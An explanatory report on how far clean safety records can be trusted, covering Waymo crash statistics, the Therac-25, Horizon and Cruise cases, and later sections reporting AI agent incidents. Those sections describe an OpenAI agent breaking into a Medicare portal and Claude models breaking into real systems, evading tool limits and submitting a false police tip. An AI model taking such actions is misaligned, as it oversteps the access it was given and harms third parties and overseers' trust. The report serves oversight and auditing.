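Some of the disagreement was unavoidable because the database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, while the California reports included at least one collision every month. But this also shows that a lack of news stories is weak evidence about how often a fleet crashes. The database never recorded more than 4 incidents in a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions a month to California.

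### A comparison worked through

Teoh and his coauthors work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by American car insurers. They compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024:

1. **Count.** They reduced 1,692 reports from all companies to 977 separate crashes, and then to 736 by removing events on private property, events with a person driving, and events that were not really crashes. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. The answer was yes or maybe for 159 crashes, of which 64 involved a Waymo car with no driver.
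2. **Exposure.** Waymo's published figures put the driverless distance at 49.96 million miles, none of it on freeways. The crash rate is 64 / 49.96, or 1.28 per million miles.
3. **Benchmark.** In the same urban areas and years, again without freeways, police recorded 901,525 crash involvements over 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million.
4. **Unreported crashes.** Drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. The judgment in step 1 allows for this by leaving out Waymo crashes that a person would probably not have reported either.

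Waymo's rate is 0.32 times the human rate, or 68% lower. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values that the data leave plausible, follows from the two counts. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is about

√(1/64 + 1/901,525) = 0.125

Dividing and multiplying 0.32 by e^(1.96 × 0.125), or 1.28, gives an interval from 0.25 to 0.40. Almost all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's 64 crashes, so more data on human drivers would hardly narrow the interval.

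The benchmark has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two human drivers is one crash involving two human-driven vehicles, while a collision between a Waymo car and a human driver involves only one Waymo vehicle. Waymo notes on its safety page that the national rate in 2022 was 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The lower figure was appropriate for Aurora's trucks only because Aurora excludes collisions it doesn't attribute to its own system.

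A pooled rate can mislead if the fleet and the human drivers divide their miles differently among cities. More than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix, where human drivers have the highest crash rate of the four cities. At the human crash rate for each city, Waymo would have had about 192 crashes. It had 64, which is 67% fewer and almost the same reduction as the pooled rate gives.

The results for single cities are much less certain. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate was 35% lower than the human rate, but with only 25 crashes the interval runs from about 4% to 56% lower. In Austin, Waymo had two crashes where human drivers would have had 1.9, so its true rate could be anywhere from far below the human rate to three times as high.

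The weakest step is the judgment about which crashes to count. As a check, Teoh and colleagues looked at whether the reports mentioned police involvement. Police were mentioned in 68% of the crashes they had marked "yes", 42% of those marked "maybe" and 16% of those marked "no", and they took this as a sign that their count was, if anything, too high. But because they marked so many crashes "no", these percentages imply police involvement in about 180 of the 736 crashes, more than the 159 they counted. If the same percentages hold for Waymo's driverless cars, police were involved in about 83 of their crashes instead of 64, and the cars still crashed much less often than human drivers, with a reduction of 59%. Police may turn up without filing a report, so 83 could be too high.

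Reading every description also takes a long time. By the time the results appeared in July 2026, Waymo had driven more than five times the distance studied. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the data system isn't good enough for continuously monitoring a large-scale expansion.

### Waymo's own studies

Waymo's researchers use the same federal crash reports but a different benchmark. They start with police records of passenger-vehicle crashes in the counties where Waymo operates, and give more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, they also raise the human rate, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of such crashes are not reported to the police.

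*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025. Waymo's rates were significantly lower than the human benchmarks for crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury or death. The largest reduction was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, which were 96% less frequent (interval 87% to 99%).

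Waymo's safety page extends the comparison to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. The counts and intervals below are inferred from the rates and reductions on that page, with the human rate treated as exact.

| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
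| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

These narrow intervals cover only random variation in Waymo's crashes. The choice of benchmark matters more, as a comparison with the IIHS figures shows.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's page | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, all cities | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Waymo, all cities | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Reduction, all cities | 82% | 81% |
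| Human drivers, San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| Waymo, San Francisco | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Reduction, San Francisco | 90% | 76% |

Waymo and IIHS find nearly identical overall reductions, although both of Waymo's rates are about two and a half times as high as the IIHS rates. Waymo counts every reported injury and corrects the human rate upward, while IIHS leaves out crashes that a person would probably not have reported. The two analyses also cover different periods. In San Francisco, Waymo's human rate is five times as high as the IIHS rate, partly because the IIHS figure also covers Oakland and the surrounding area.

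Each method is internally consistent, so Waymo's rate from one should not be compared with the human rate from the other, except as a worst case. Even in that case, Waymo's higher rate of 0.67 is 55% below the lower human rate of 1.49.

Waymo employees chose the outcomes and the benchmark, and the company has an interest in the result. But the crash reports are public, the 2025 study was peer-reviewed, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The mileage is harder to check because only Waymo can measure it, and IIHS also relied on Waymo's figures. Still, to explain the whole reduction in injuries, Waymo would have to overstate its mileage more than fivefold, which is hard to believe.

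Robotaxis also often drive empty, which lowers injury counts because there is no one inside to be hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that IIHS counted had no one aboard. Fewer injuries for this reason may benefit the public, but they are not evidence of better driving. Counting airbag deployments avoids this problem because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in deployments is just as large.

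### Insurance claims

When a Waymo car injures someone or damages their property, that person can file a liability claim. Claims are a partly independent record because the claimant, rather than Waymo, writes them and has a reason to make sure they are recorded. They also reflect responsibility better than a count of all crashes does, and Waymo doesn't decide alone who was at fault.

The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, first studied 3.8 million driverless miles and found 76% fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers, and no injury claims. A later study by the same group covered 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that it found nine property-damage claims and two injury claims, rates 88% and 92% below those of human drivers. The rates were still 86% and 90% lower than for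 newer human-driven cars, which have better safety equipment.

The clean record on injury claims did not last, but it was a good guide to later performance. The later study implies that human drivers have about one injury claim per million miles. At that rate, they would have had only about a 2% chance of driving 3.8 million miles without one.

Two injury claims are too few for a precise estimate. If we treat the human claim rate as known, the reduction could be anywhere from about 71% to 99% for injury claims and from about 77% to 95% for property damage claims.

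The claims studies are not fully independent either, because Waymo staff co-wrote them and the company supplied the mileage figures. People can also take months or years to file an injury claim, so the most recent miles may look safer than they were. A company could also settle a small claim directly, before an insurer records it.

### Which crashes are missing

When a company doesn't publish its mileage, researchers can still study its mix of crash types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) does this for every operator in the federal data. It collects 2,450 crashes and compares the 828 from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-recorded crashes. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted the crash descriptions by type.

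The share of driverless crashes that involved only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the share for human drivers, depending on which crashes Jang included. The share in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. These ratios don't measure how often the vehicles crash, because a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

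Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS data, about half the human share. Waymo's rate of single-vehicle crashes was 85% lower than the human rate, while its rate for all crashes was 68% lower. Both analyses also found that driverless cars rarely run into the vehicle ahead. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes in the IIHS data, Waymo cars were the striking vehicle 2 times and the struck vehicle 13 times. Among human drivers the two numbers are equal, because every such crash has one striking and one struck vehicle.

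By the IIHS rates, other drivers rear-ended Waymo cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars, though the interval just includes no difference. This is some evidence against the possibility that the cars brake abruptly and cause others to hit them, which would make the ratio look good while creating a new danger. The mix alone can't rule that out.

The studies disagree about intersections. Waymo's figures show an especially large reduction in injuries there (96%), which fits Jang's result for turning vehicles. In the IIHS data, side-on and angled crashes fell by 61%, slightly less than crashes overall. Both results could be right because they cover different crash categories and severities, but the 96% reduction can't be assumed to apply to every kind of intersection crash.

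Jang also found traps in the federal data that could catch a careless analyst:

- Waymo enters "none" for the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Selecting only "none" gave 455 Waymo crashes and one from any other company.
- In 791 crashes a tow truck took away only the automated vehicle, and in 159 it took the other vehicle. Companies often tow a car because it can't resume driving by itself, so a tow is a poor sign of a severe crash.
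- Among the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of those with driverless cars and 66% of those with human drivers. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raised the 28% to 44%, which removes about 42% of the gap.

The companies' wording also affected the results. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other one. The language model classified only 7 of them that way after reading the companies' descriptions. Jang therefore used the contact data to analyze rear-end crashes. The IIHS researchers judged severity and responsibility from the same kind of description. They may have been harder to mislead than the model, but they had no other account of most crashes.

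### Which severities the mileage can settle

Waymo has already driven enough miles to draw conclusions about airbag deployments and injuries of any kind. The same is true of serious injuries for the fleet as a whole, since even the low end of the interval is an 85% reduction.

A record of no serious-injury crashes is stronger evidence of safety in some cities than in others. In Atlanta, Waymo reports a 100% reduction in such crashes because it has had none in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 over that distance, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none. Waymo also had none in Los Angeles, where human drivers would have had about ten, so luck is not a plausible explanation there.

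An insurer pricing coverage for one city has to use data from other cities as well. In Jang's pricing model, which used 116 million Waymo miles, a city's own record supplied only 12% to 46% of the estimate of its crash rate. Waymo's results also come from city streets without much snow, and the company has too few freeway miles for a comparison.

The data don't yet show whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because, it says, it has not yet driven far enough for a significant result. The human rate in the IIHS data is 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles, twice the national death rate used earlier, mainly because it counts each vehicle in a fatal crash. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six in 271.3 million miles. Waymo's three crashes with serious injuries or deaths include any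 fatal ones for which it obtained a police report. If only one was fatal, the fleet's record would be significantly better than the human rate, but if all three were, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having three or fewer.

All these figures also combine many software versions. In the first half of 2026, Waymo drove about 3.5 million miles a week in its four largest markets. By the rule of three, four weeks at that rate without a serious injury would be enough to show that a single version was no worse than human drivers on that measure. Showing the same for fatal crashes would take 38 weeks without one, and few versions are likely to stay in use that long.

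### The school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven past such buses. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) describes a software defect that could make a car drive past a bus after first slowing or stopping.

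NHTSA began investigating in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going around a stopped school bus. Waymo told the agency that it had finished updating the software on all affected cars by November 17, and it filed a recall in December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). The filing reported no collisions (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*).

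On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether Waymo's software update had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the agency had identified "a large number" of incidents, most of them after the update. The agency did not publish the total. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) reports that schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta.

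None of this contradicts the crash statistics. A car that passes a stopped bus without touching anyone adds nothing to the federal count, the injury rate or the insurance claims, even though each such event is a near miss or could easily have become one. Lin and colleagues would call this a mismatch between what the data measure and what people want to know, which is whether the cars drive safely around children. A fleet can have a low overall crash rate despite a fault in one situation if that situation is a tiny part of the operational profile and usually ends without harm.

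Most of the incidents came after the update, but the update may still have helped, because by then Waymo's fleet was driving many more miles and schools had started to look for violations. If the later incidents are confirmed, they show that the update did not fully solve the problem, whatever their share of the total.

Waymo responds that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. A citation requires a camera or a witness and an authority that decides to act, so some violations will go unpunished. The period also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Later software may have fixed the fault, but this clean record is weak evidence of that unless Waymo also reports how many stopped school buses its cars encountered.

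The cars' cameras should allow Waymo to count those encounters and check each one. If its current software had handled all of its 3,000 encounters with stopped school buses correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate would be one in 1,000. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, so a fair comparison would need their failure rate per encounter, which the crash databases do not contain.

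## Inquiries into failures that were denied, withheld or noticed late

Schools in Austin and Atlanta recorded violations by Waymo's cars that the crash statistics left out. The cases below involve more serious failures, which outsiders often had to document. In each, the official record stayed clean after the system failed because the people responsible denied the failure, kept it from regulators or did not notice it.

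### Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built the Therac-25 to treat cancer with radiation. Eleven hospitals and clinics in the United States and Canada installed one. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how the machine gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. Producing X-rays took about 100 times as much beam current because a metal target and a filter absorbed most of the energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam. If the machine fired the X-ray current while the turntable was set for electrons, nothing absorbed the excess.

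The previous model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, some of it reused from the older machines. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10^-11 and gave no justification for the figure. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then explained under questioning that this meant 2,700 hours of use. Even with no failures in that time, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be one per 900 hours.

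| Overdose | AECL's answer to the hospital | What the answer left out |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | The beam could not have gone unspread. | AECL had not investigated the injury. |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | A switch had probably failed, and changes had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. | AECL could not reproduce the switch failure. |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | No malfunction or operator error could have caused the injury, and there had apparently been no similar cases. | AECL knew about Hamilton, and the Georgia patient had sued. |
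| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | An overdose was impossible, and AECL knew of no others. | AECL now also had Yakima's letter. |

Leveson and Turner conclude that some AECL managers must have known about the Georgia lawsuit by November 1985, although the company said it learned of it in March 1986. Each hospital had seen only one injury and had to rely on the manufacturer to tell it about others. Yakima's physicist later wrote that the staff had ruled out an overdose partly because AECL claimed such a large improvement in safety.

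The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients over two years without a serious accident. By the rule of three, this leaves an upper bound of about one overdose per 167 patients. The failure needed an operator who typed quickly:

1. The operator entered "x" for X-rays by mistake, and the software began setting the magnets, which took about eight seconds.
2. She corrected the entry to "e" for electrons before the eight seconds were up.
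3. The software was supposed to watch for changes during this time, but it stopped checking after setting the first magnet.
4. The turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings.

The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and a dose far below the one prescribed. The operator was used to harmless interruptions, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations suggested he received 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months after the treatment.

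AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day but could not reproduce the malfunction, and suggested an electrical problem instead. The clinic put the machine back into service on April 7. Four days later, with the same operator at the keyboard, it gave another patient a fatal overdose.

Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, then worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. AECL could not reproduce it until Hager explained that the typing had to be fast. The operator had become faster with experience, so the failure had become more likely as the clinic's long clean run continued.

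The same fault had occurred on the Therac-20 without hurting anyone. At a University of Chicago teaching center, fuses blew up to three times a week whenever a new class of students used the machine, then stopped blowing for months. After hearing about Tyler, the physicist Frank Borger found that the students' unusual ways of editing the settings triggered the software fault. The protective circuits had kept the beam off every time, so each blown fuse was a near miss. Anyone who had looked into the pattern earlier could have found the fault before the Therac-25 injured patients.

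Correcting this error was not enough, because a different one caused the Yakima machine to overdose another patient in January 1987. A one-byte counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the software then skipped a check on the turntable. Like the 787's counter, it caused a failure only at one particular value. In February the American and Canadian authorities told AECL to have hospitals stop routine treatment, and the company eventually added hardware safeguards.

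The official record could hardly have revealed the problem sooner, because until Congress changed the law in 1990, manufacturers and importers had to report injuries but hospitals did not. A government study found that the Food and Drug Administration learned of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. If only 1% of failures are reported, the upper bound on the failure rate from a clean record is 100 times what it would be if every failure were reported. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, there was no official investigation even after six overdoses. Much of what is known about them comes from lawsuits and from the regulators' correspondence with AECL.

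### The Post Office's Horizon system

The British Post Office began installing Horizon, a computerized accounting system run by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Most branches belong to self-employed subpostmasters. If a branch held less cash than Horizon calculated, its subpostmaster had to make up the difference, and the Post Office itself often prosecuted them. Courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015 in cases that relied on Horizon's data.

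The Post Office maintained that Horizon was robust and told many subpostmasters that nobody else was having problems like theirs, as AECL had told hospitals. Fujitsu's support staff kept a Known Error Log, which described faults and how to work around them. In 2010, staff from both companies discussed a fault that had produced wrong balances at about 60 branches. According to notes of the meeting, news of the fault could affect court cases in which subpostmasters disputed Horizon's figures. That autumn a jury convicted the subpostmaster Seema Misra of theft, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

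*Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009, but the decisive evidence came out only when 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office. The Post Office at first resisted handing over the error log. With access to it, the claimants' expert could match faults to shortfalls that the Post Office had blamed on branches. In December 2019 the High Court found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust", that its faults could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had denied for years that anyone could do this.

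The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. Parliament overturned most of the rest by statute in May 2024, about 25 years after the first branches received the system.

### The presumption that computers work

English law had made it harder for subpostmasters to defend themselves. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament abolished this rule in 1999, as the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, had recommended in 1997. Courts now presume, unless there is evidence to the contrary, that "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time". According to the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies in London (IALS, 2020), the Law Commission made clear that these instruments include computers.

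Ladkin, Littlewood and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Law Commission presumption concerning the dependability of computer evidence* that neither rule reflects how software behaves. A computer with a latent fault can process thousands of transactions correctly and get the next one wrong, with no visible sign that anything has changed. An operator who certified under the old rule that the computer was "operating properly" could be honest and still be wrong about the disputed transaction.

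Even a very low failure rate doesn't justify the presumption. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12,000 branches submit accounts every month, that a software fault creates a false shortfall in one account in 10,000, and that theft by a subpostmaster creates a real one equally often. Horizon's figures would be correct for 99.99% of accounts. But each year there would be about 14 false shortfalls and 14 thefts, so a shortfall alone would give only even odds of theft. Prosecutors pick accounts with shortfalls, and failures are far more common among those than among accounts overall.

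A defendant can overturn the presumption with evidence of a failure, but the operator usually holds that evidence. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, notes that subpostmasters had no way to produce it, and that trying to rebut the presumption is prohibitively expensive for defendants generally. Before the civil case, subpostmasters would have needed entries from a log that few of them knew existed.

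There is still a serious case for keeping some version of the presumption. Nearly every trial now involves phone records, bank statements or other computer output, and most of it is correct. The old requirement applied to all of this output, and the Law Commission found the requirement cumbersome. It was particularly hard to meet for someone relying on another company's computer records. The commission also thought that most computer errors were either obvious or due to wrong data. The presumption was not the only cause of the Horizon convictions. Prosecutors already had a duty to disclose evidence that could help the defense, and the Post Office failed to disclose it.

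These arguments support a simple rule for undisputed records better than they support a presumption against a defendant who says the computer is wrong. Horizon's errors were often not obvious to the subpostmaster. In *English law's evidential presumption that computer systems are reliable*, Marshall (2020) argues that the High Court judgments show that the presumption is unsafe. The Ministry of Justice asked a group of lawyers and computer scientists for recommendations, and in 2020 they proposed a compromise. A party relying on a computer would first have to disclose the system's known errors, software changes and audits. It would have to prove that the system was reliable only if these raised doubts. Disclosure would take little effort for a well-run system, and in Horizon's case it would have put the error log before the court at the start.

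The ministry opened a call for evidence on January 21, 2025. Respondents included PROBabLE Futures (2025), an academic project on AI in criminal justice. The ministry suggested separating evidence that software generates from evidence that a device merely records, such as photographs. Breathalyzers and similar instruments would remain under the old presumption. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, questions that exemption because software now controls most of these instruments too, and computer scientists do not generally presume that software is reliable. The presumption was still in place when Thimbleby (2025), in *A framework to update the Common Law presumption*, called for regulating developers and digital technology as part of a wider reform.

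### Cruise

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

Cruise's first public statements described the other driver's role and the taxi's braking, but not the dragging. The next day, its staff met officials from the city, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), but did not mention the dragging. Cruise also left it out of its first written report to NHTSA. The staff had meant to show officials the full video instead of describing the dragging themselves, but a poor internet connection disrupted at least some of the showings. The DMV maintained that it had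 seen only the part up to the taxi's first stop.

The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on October 13. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety.

Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Its report, published in January 2024, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meeting with the DMV. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had tried to deceive officials. Cruise paid for the report, so the finding about the 100 employees is stronger evidence than the more favorable one about intent. Cruise later admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

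The penalties were small for a company that had been spending hundreds of millions of dollars a quarter:

- $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission
- $1.5 million to NHTSA
- $500,000 under the agreement with prosecutors

The other consequences were far more serious. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software and stopped operating its driverless fleet. Its chief executive resigned, and General Motors ended the robotaxi business in December 2024.

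Even if everyone had been honest, a count that assigned one cause to each crash could have left this one out, because the human driver caused the first impact. But driving on with a person under the car was a separate failure, caused entirely by the software.

### The OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

A pedestrian's injuries are evidence that the company does not control, but when an AI agent breaks into a website, the clearest evidence may be in the developer's own logs.

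On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It ran without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and texts released in parliament:

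| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal. | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date, after a review of past runs. | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare. | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff notice the email. | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the vulnerability. | 88 |
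| About September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach. | 92 |

OpenAI took almost two months to find the breach and another four weeks to report it. It sent the report at 2:42 a.m. to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The government then took another week to tell the prime minister's office, but most of the delay was OpenAI's fault. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that it had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI*).

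In its email, OpenAI wrote that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. The company had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, personal information or passwords, deleted data, or kept a way back in. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the government confirmed the agent had accessed public and non-public files. Three other government systems were potentially compromised, according to the headline of *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026).

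The direct harm seems to have been small, though the evidence for this is largely OpenAI's reading of its own logs. OpenAI offered the agency a briefing and supporting evidence, which would have let the agency check OpenAI's account against the server's records. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

In another case, a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki earlier in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed this only after a Reuters story. In that story, unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which is narrower than the accusation about executives.

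### Anthropic's reviews of its own logs

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organizations in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude published a software package that was live for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. In another, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the system was not part of the exercise. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the organizations had noticed before Anthropic told them.

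*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic's search of about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these tests in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. The tests included a fourth break-in, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

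The company then widened its search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

This result is reassuring, but less so than the size of the search suggests. The search found all four known incidents, but at 95% confidence that is compatible with it detecting as few as 47% of incidents, even if the four were typical of those still hidden. They may have been easier to find, since Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search. The reviewer was also a Claude model, which could share blind spots with the models it was checking. Still, a search of this size can find failures that no outsider could, and Anthropic published its own mistake in the first search.

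On October 9 Anthropic published a broader review, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which groups the actions into four types:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

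Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported that the police did not know until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

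Like the Therac-20's fuses, the spam marking prevented harm but also hid the event from the people who might have complained. A better-written tip could have reached detectives and wasted their time on a real case.

Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases it has found as minimal and considers them much less serious than the earlier break-ins. It attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. The company notified the government agencies involved, briefed the White House and said it was changing its training. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut live web access for internal evaluations. Cutting access immediately prevents the same harm in those tests, but new training has to be tested before anyone can know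 whether it worked. Anthropic withheld the names of the organizations, partly to protect their systems, so outsiders can check its account of the impact only where an organization comes forward, as the Philadelphia police did.

### How long the failures stayed hidden

| Failure | What exposed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 overdoses | A hospital physicist who reproduced the fault | 10 months after the first overdose |
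| False shortfalls in Horizon | Subpostmasters, journalists and a lawsuit that forced disclosure | About 20 years from introduction to judgment |
| Dragging by a Cruise taxi | Another agency, which alerted the DMV | At most 11 days |
| Medicare breach | OpenAI's own review | 83 days until it told the agency |
| Fourth Claude break-in | Preparation of transcripts for METR | About 7 months |
| False police tip | Anthropic's own disclosure | 81 days until it told the police |

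Cruise's omission lasted the shortest time, even though many employees knew of the dragging. There was a video, several agencies were asking about the same crash, and one agency could tell another what the company had left out. Horizon's faults stayed hidden the longest because the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled the logs and the courts presumed the system was right. In the Medicare and Philadelphia cases, the affected agencies learned of the failure only because the developer told them.

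These delays shorten the period for which a recent clean record is good evidence. If failures take about 80 days to come to light and a fleet of agents has had six clean months, most failures would have had time to surface only if they happened in about the first 100 days. The true average delay is probably longer than the measured one, which leaves out failures that are still hidden.

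## How to audit a claimed record, step by step

When only the operator holds the logs, outsiders can't tell a clean record from a badly kept one. An auditor with access to the logs can check how much operation the record covers, which failures it could have missed, and how much of it applies to the system now in use. Later steps of the eight below use results from earlier ones. The running example is a fleet of trucks with 440,000 clean miles, and its other numbers are invented.

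### 1. Fix the claim

Before looking at any data, the auditor writes the claim down in a form that could turn out to be false. It needs five parts:

- the event that would break the record
- the amount of exposure, with start and end dates
- the versions of the hardware and software
- the conditions of operation
- the person or group that decides whether an event counts

If one of these is left open, the operator can settle it later, after seeing which answer keeps the record clean.

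Pan and colleagues similarly require a failure definition, an operating envelope and evidence for any claim about an AI system's reliability. For an AI agent, exposure might mean hours of work or the number of tool calls. They would also consider it reliable behavior when a system notices a gap in its reasoning and asks a person for help. That is sensible, but an agent that always asked for help would have a perfect record, so the auditor should count those requests separately.

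### 2. Rebuild the exposure

The upper bound depends on the mileage. If the fleet really drove 350,000 miles instead of 440,000, the bound rises from 6.8 to 8.6 collisions per million miles.

The auditor should therefore rebuild the total from sources the operator doesn't control, such as customers' freight bills, fuel receipts and the truck maker's odometer data. Looking up a sample of the operator's logged trips in the customers' records can expose invented miles, and looking up a sample of the customers' trips in the log can expose trips missing from the log. Missing trips are more worrying, because the operator might have removed a trip after something went wrong on it.

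### 3. Compare the record with independent ones

Police reports, insurance claims, repair invoices and calls to roadside assistance can contain events that the operator missed. The auditor can also estimate how many events appear on none of these lists by using capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. The same calculation applies when two teams search a program for bugs.

Suppose the operator lists 40 collisions, the independent sources list 30, and 20 are on both lists. The operator caught 20 of the 30 independent events, or two-thirds. If it caught two-thirds of all collisions, the total is

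40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The two lists together contain 50 different collisions, so about 10 are on neither. Because these numbers are small, the 95% confidence interval for the missing collisions is wide, from zero to about 20.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an event more likely to be on the other. Severe crashes usually break this assumption because everyone records them. Suppose 12 of the 20 shared collisions were severe, and both lists include every severe collision. That leaves 28 minor collisions on one list and 18 on the other, with 8 in common, which implies 63 minor collisions and 75 in total. Both lists would then be missing 25 collisions instead of 10, so the auditor should do the calculation separately for each level of severity.

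The calculation can't give an estimate for a perfect record, because the operator's list and the overlap are both empty and the formula becomes 0 × 30 / 0. If the independent list is also empty, there may have been no collisions, or neither source may be able to detect them.

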